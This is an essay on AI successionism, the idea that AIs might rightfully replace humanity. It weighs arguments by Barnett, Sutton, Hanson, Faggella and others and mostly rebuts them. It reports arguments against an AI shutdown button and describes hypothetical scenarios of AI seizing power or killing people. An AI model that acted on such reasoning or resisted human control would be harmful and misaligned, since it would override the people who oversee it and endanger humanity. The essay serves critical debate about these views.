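Barnett called the death of every human being a devastating tragedy and wrote that he did not want anyone to be replaced by force. He was disputing a common argument for delaying AI, which treats extinction by AI like extinction by asteroid. In his view, an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, so even a tiny reduction in that risk might be worth an enormous sacrifice. But AIs that killed everyone might build their own civilisation, and if it had value, the loss would be terrible, though not total. He suspects that people who treat the two disasters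 alike are favouring their own species.

Barnett is right that a planet of happy machines would be better than a dead one. But critics pointed out that he had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. He replied that it might just as easily be worth more, so we should suspend judgement. But the two possibilities are not equally well supported. Many people are living good lives now, so we know human lives can be worth living, whereas nobody knows whether any machine feels anything.

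Barnett also argued that delaying advanced AI would cause deaths, because it might cure diseases and slow ageing. He thought that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent had a personal reason to prefer speed. Whether they do depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk. About 55 million people die each year. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about two-thirds of a percentage point. This calculation counts only people alive today, so the result is the same whoever inherits the planet.

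### How children differ from conquerors

Children do not cause their parents' deaths. A woman who dies at 85 would have died at about the same age if she had never had a daughter. If AIs killed everybody this year, each person would lose roughly 40 years of life on average, or some 330 billion years in total. The fact that everyone would eventually have died anyway would not justify killing them, just as it would not excuse a nurse who poisoned hospital patients.

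Barnett could answer that he was comparing what exists afterwards, not how people died. On an impartial view over millions of years, the early deaths of eight billion people might be a small part of the total. But then the comparison with generations adds nothing to his argument, which depends entirely on assuming that the AIs' lives would be about as good as those of future humans.

Human children are not a rival population, because they belong to the same families as the old and are helpless for years. By the time they are strong enough to force their parents out of their home, they usually don't want to. AIs could arrive in millions of copies within a few years, with no such ties to anyone.

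Children also tend to care about many of the same things as their parents. One of Barnett's critics argued that shared genes and culture transmit values far more reliably than anything we know how to do with AI. The critic added that living people inherited the world from earlier generations and have obligations to later ones, so they have no right to give it away. Barnett replied that future AIs would not be arbitrary strangers, because human data and human training methods would shape them. Language models do learn a great deal about what people value, but it is possible to know what people value without caring about it, as con artists do.

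Another reader objected that this kind of reasoning could make genocide acceptable if the killers got more out of life than their victims. Suppose an army kills everyone on a continent and settles it with its own people, who are happier and more numerous. All the victims would have died within 120 years anyway, new people have taken their place, and civilisation continues. Barnett's comparison fits every detail of this case, yet the massacre is plainly much worse than an ordinary change of generations.

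Barnett answered that he condemns such killing and denies only that it would destroy all future value. So he isn't excusing genocide, but the comparison still fails. Even if the settlers live well and their happiness is worth having, the massacre is no less a crime. The objection also doesn't depend on favouring one species, since both the killers and the victims are human.

Replacing humanity with AI is comparable to one generation succeeding another only if people live out their lives and leave the world to machines instead of grandchildren, as in Shiller's voluntary replacement. Several better-known writers who describe AIs as our offspring have a less gentle replacement in mind, or do not say which kind they mean.

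### Sutton, Hanson and Faggella

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and humans turned out not to be the final form of intelligent life. He told the magazine Jacobin for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction is "not the point", because humanity's light, including its understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". The article also quotes him as saying that "we should not resist succession".

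Sutton has also used the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but parents can do without one because a small child is too weak to do much harm and the police can stop an adult who turns violent. If a grown son set out to kill his whole family, his parents would want somebody to stop him, however much they loved him.

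Price also asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be a reason to accept a successor that isn't biologically human, but it is no reason to accept its killing people.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He added that people could choose to see the new minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. But parenthood does not depend on attitude, since a woman is her son's mother whether or not she is proud of him. If calling AIs our children is a choice of attitude, it can't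 be evidence that the attitude is right.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also regards AIs as descendants. He thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, because human descendants would also have values we would find strange. Few people would cripple their great-grandchildren's minds to prevent this, so he asks why they would do it to AIs. This is a good question about change over many centuries, but if values changed that much within twenty years, people with the old values would have to live under the power of beings with the new ones.

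Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots share their laws. Pensioners who retire abroad may have few skills to offer the local economy, but they can live comfortably if the country protects their savings. If robots used the same property law among themselves, they would have a reason not to rob humans. This is the best reply to the fear that successors would take everything, but European settlers in North America kept careful title deeds among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. In any case, humans whom the law did protect would not have been replaced.

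Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more explicit about humanity stepping aside. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss and value we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

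Perhaps we should pass on the torch, as in Faggella's image, but one torch can light another without going out. The image supports building conscious machines and sending them to the stars, but it supports ending humanity only if humans would be in the machines' way.

One AI company researcher at the symposium told Vox that it would be acceptable if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human text. A city's library is full of human text too, but if a flood drowned everyone in the city, no one would say that the residents lived on in the library.

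### Preferring one's own kind

Panickssery (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, objects to replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that "smarter, kinder, happier people" could take their place, and she thinks successionists deny that this preference counts for anything. People who resist these arguments are often told that they treat human flesh as the only thing with moral value. Panickssery agrees that such a view would be hard to justify, but her objection does not depend on it.

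She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with an imaginary case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, they are not what the chimps became, and calling them the chimps' children because the chimps bred them would not change that.

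Readers asked whether Panickssery should also accept a much faster, simulated version of evolution. She said she might if the simulation were faithful and everyone in it lived a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not just for the grandchildren they might have. She is unsure about editing her own genes one at a time until she had the genome of a distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step. She therefore cares about descent and consent rather than biological bodies as such.

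One reader objected that an inborn preference for humans might be something to suppress, just as he works hard to suppress his inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him. He added that people can love those who are not their kin, and that he would want to meet a successor and see whether it moved him as a child at play does. Another commenter answered that the urge to hurt opponents undermines our other aims, whereas love of family mostly doesn't. The first reader thought that preferring humans could also conflict with his other aims if it excluded conscious AIs.

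He has a point, because loyalty to one's family does not justify evicting the neighbours. But even someone with no special fondness for humanity could object that killing or sterilising people violates their ordinary rights. Panickssery's preference matters more when nobody is forced and people must choose between having children and making way for machines. It gives them a legitimate reason to have children, just as Williams thought humans could properly side with humans.

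Panickssery expects most people to want their species to continue, and she is probably right about people today. But that preference may not protect her if other people stop sharing it. One commenter imagined a future majority that considered it child abuse to have an unenhanced child, because the child would suffer more than necessary. Panickssery would then need a right to refuse.

### Why the idea spreads

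The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) asks in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why anyone finds successionism attractive. Kulveit treats ideas as things that mutate, combine and compete for believers, whether or not they are true. An idea can spread because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Becoming obsolete is sad to imagine, and extinction is frightening. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from two centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better.

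The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases worries about AI by making the engineer a hero and the frightening outcome a happy one. Kulveit lists the image of AIs as our children among the older ideas people can use to build this belief, along with contempt for human beings, the campaign against speciesism and the claim that history is heading in one direction. He recommends that people pause whenever an elegant solution to these worries casts them as enlightened or heroic.

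Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticised Kulveit for explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write much the same essay about the fear of AI, arguing that people might enjoy believing they are among the few who can see the end coming. Another reader added that if we explain beliefs only by the comfort they bring, we can't recognise the ones people reached by careful reasoning.

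Kulveit accepted that he could have used any of several ideologies as his example, but defended choosing successionism by arguing that it helps nobody predict events or solve practical problems, so its spread needs some other explanation. He also said the versions he discussed had almost no support among philosophers. That is true of the internet slogans, but Shiller had published a philosophical defence of artificial replacement, which did not promise readers that they would be heroes, eight years earlier.

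Kulveit's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, successionism should be most common among the people closest to the development of AI. The guest list at Faggella's symposium fits that prediction, but it also fits the opposite theory, that those who understand AI best have thought hardest about what should follow it. Even a complete explanation of why Sutton believes something would not show that he is wrong.

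Kulveit puts his direct objections in an appendix. The best one concerns legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably need force or trickery to get their way. He also accuses them of switching between the claim that some form of succession might be desirable some day and the claim that the succession we are likely to get is good. Someone can accept the first claim and still oppose everything AI companies are now doing.

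### The improved forest

In 2026, a long critique on the internet forum LessWrong took up some of the arguments that Kulveit had left for others. It distinguishes two views, both called successionism. The first is that AIs should make the important decisions in place of humans. The second is that AIs could replace humans and animals as the only beings with experiences, and that the universe might be better for it. Someone could hold the first view and still want every human to live happily forever.

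The critique tells a parable about a person walking in a forest. A stranger offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and mechanical birds that have more of whatever the walker likes. When the walker says that real plants grow, smell nice and rustle in the wind, the stranger promises plastic ones that do all of that better, and calls the walker backward for refusing. The writer argues that nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, so an "improvement" based on such a list would probably leave something out. A list of what makes human life good would be even less complete.

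The same problem affects attempts to name one ultimate value. If that value is complexity, random noise scores highest on a standard mathematical measure of it. If it is entropy, a measure of disorder, the ideal universe is a thin cloud of gas. Faggella avoids these results by using his own term, "potentia", roughly the power of living things to develop new abilities, but the critic suspects he has only hidden the problem.

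Several readers thought the forest parable proved the opposite of what the writer intended. Loggers have cut down most of the old forests in the United States, and those that grew back often have smaller trees and fewer species. A forest with giant redwoods, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes might be better than what is there now. One reader imagined somebody who had known a wise and compassionate AI for decades, and whose affection for it, rather than any mathematical formula, led them to prefer leaving it as a descendant to having a child.

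The parable is a good answer to the claim that nothing could improve on what exists. But only plants and animals live in its forest, and no one consults them. If the forest contained a village, the quality of the new trees would not settle whether the developer may clear it. And a person who leaves an AI as a descendant is deciding for his own family, not for his neighbours'.

The critique recommends a certain territoriality, in which people may protect their lives and their descendants without first proving that they are the best possible use of the universe's atoms. A reader replied that AIs could adopt the same principle and claim everything for themselves. That objection applies to a principle that everyone may take what they want, but not to one that everyone may keep what is already theirs, which would protect humans and machines from each other. Machines could still legally buy up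 the planet under this second principle, so people who wanted to keep it would need more than property rights.

Another reader felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to future AIs, since he expected to have little in common with either. His attitude is consistent, and it shows that not everyone feels affection for distant descendants. But a takeover would first harm people who are alive today or will be born soon.

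### The argument in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, successionism had become a public controversy. On 5 October, Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk had used the image in a tweet that Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* dates to 3 August 2014. According to Quotewise, he wrote "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable.

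Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces Musk's new post and several reactions to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it had finally revealed Musk's endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that people are building a successor species. By contrast, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about AI safety.

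The post does not mention replacing anyone. A computer's bootloader normally stays on the machine after it has done its job, so the image fits the future whether or not humans survive. Musk had clearly changed his tone, because an outcome he once hoped to avoid had become a kind of success. But a bootloader succeeds if the other program starts. A person who judged humanity's success that way would have no reason to mind what happened to people afterwards, which is why the post alarmed readers even though it did not call for anyone's death.

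Two days later, an open letter about AI risk from the writer Scott Alexander to the psychologist Steven Pinker was circulating. Alexander wanted scientists to have time to make superintelligence safe, but warned that banning it for ever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Some readers thought he was recommending that humans give up power. Torres thinks he wants a superintelligence that would turn willing people into digital beings. Either way, the comparison with growing up works only if we know what a mature civilisation looks like, and Lenman denied that we do. A civilisation could also grow up by giving its existing members better medicine and wiser institutions, without replacing them.

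Others expected humanity to lose control but did not want it to. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a major AI company who thought that a superintelligence, he hoped a benevolent one, would rule humanity permanently. This was not his "preferred outcome", but he feared it less than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such optimistic futures leave little room for human self-determination. The employee was not a successionist, since he did not think the machines deserved to rule. But if enough people in his position consider the outcome settled, they may help to bring it about.

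In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he once believed in replacement. He no longer does, but he thinks its supporters deserve a hearing because there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. There is indeed no such reason, but superiority does not entitle anyone to take someone else's place.

Vox argues that people who dislike successionism need a positive vision of their own. Humans have always changed, so a humanism that tried to preserve them exactly as they are would not last. But Vox also argues that anything valuable is valuable to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

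### Transformed people and newly built minds

Torres contrasts people who want the successors to be transformed human beings with those who would build independent AIs from scratch and let them displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, cites the investor Peter Thiel as someone who wants transformation. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might some day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Amodei says this carries risks, and he does not say that the biological species should die out, so his words do not support counting him among people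 who favour extinction.

The identity analogy could apply to people who become posthuman gradually and by choice, but not to an AI built from scratch, because calling that AI our child means accepting that it is someone else. Anyone who uses the family image therefore accepts the conceptual form of the separate-group objection, and the only question left open is how the AI will treat humanity.

Even when the successors are transformed people, the analogy applies only to those who change. A biologist at Faggella's symposium told Vox that only a select group would make the transition. If a banker uploads himself and his firm then takes a village's water to cool its computers, perhaps the banker has grown up, but the analogy doesn't apply to the villagers who lost their water.

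Many people hope that posthumans and humans could live side by side. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible, because posthumans of either kind would want the resources humans use.

That prediction is too confident. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans who could collect the rest could leave us the planet and lose almost nothing, like someone with two billion dollars giving away one. But rich people refuse strangers a dollar every day, and posthumans might want the Earth's materials long before they could build anything around the Sun. Leaving us the Earth would be a small sacrifice for posthumans who cared about us even slightly, but those who did not care at all would have no reason to make it. Humans would therefore have to be able to defend their place, or make sure of their successors' goodwill, before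 giving up power.

### A worthy heir that takes over by force

Suppose that engineers build what Faggella hopes for, a conscious AI that is wiser and kinder than any human. It might take power without hurting anyone, abolish poverty and let people live as they like. Humanity would not have been exterminated, but the AI would have wronged the people who had refused to hand over power. Similarly, a daughter who seizes her competent parents' bank accounts wrongs them even if she invests the money well.

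If the AI killed people to make room for better lives, its merits would be an even weaker defense. A supporter might say that a worthy successor would never do this. But then the killing would show that the engineers had failed to build one, so nobody could defend the takeover by citing the AI's worth. A strict utilitarian might instead accept that a worthy AI could kill us for the greater good, but the victims would have the same complaint as people massacred by a happier nation.

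Being the rightful heir would not excuse exterminating humanity either. In New York in 1882, Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate but was thinking of changing his will. The will was valid, and Palmer would probably have inherited under it if he had waited. In 1889, the state's highest court ruled that he could not have the property because he had murdered his grandfather.
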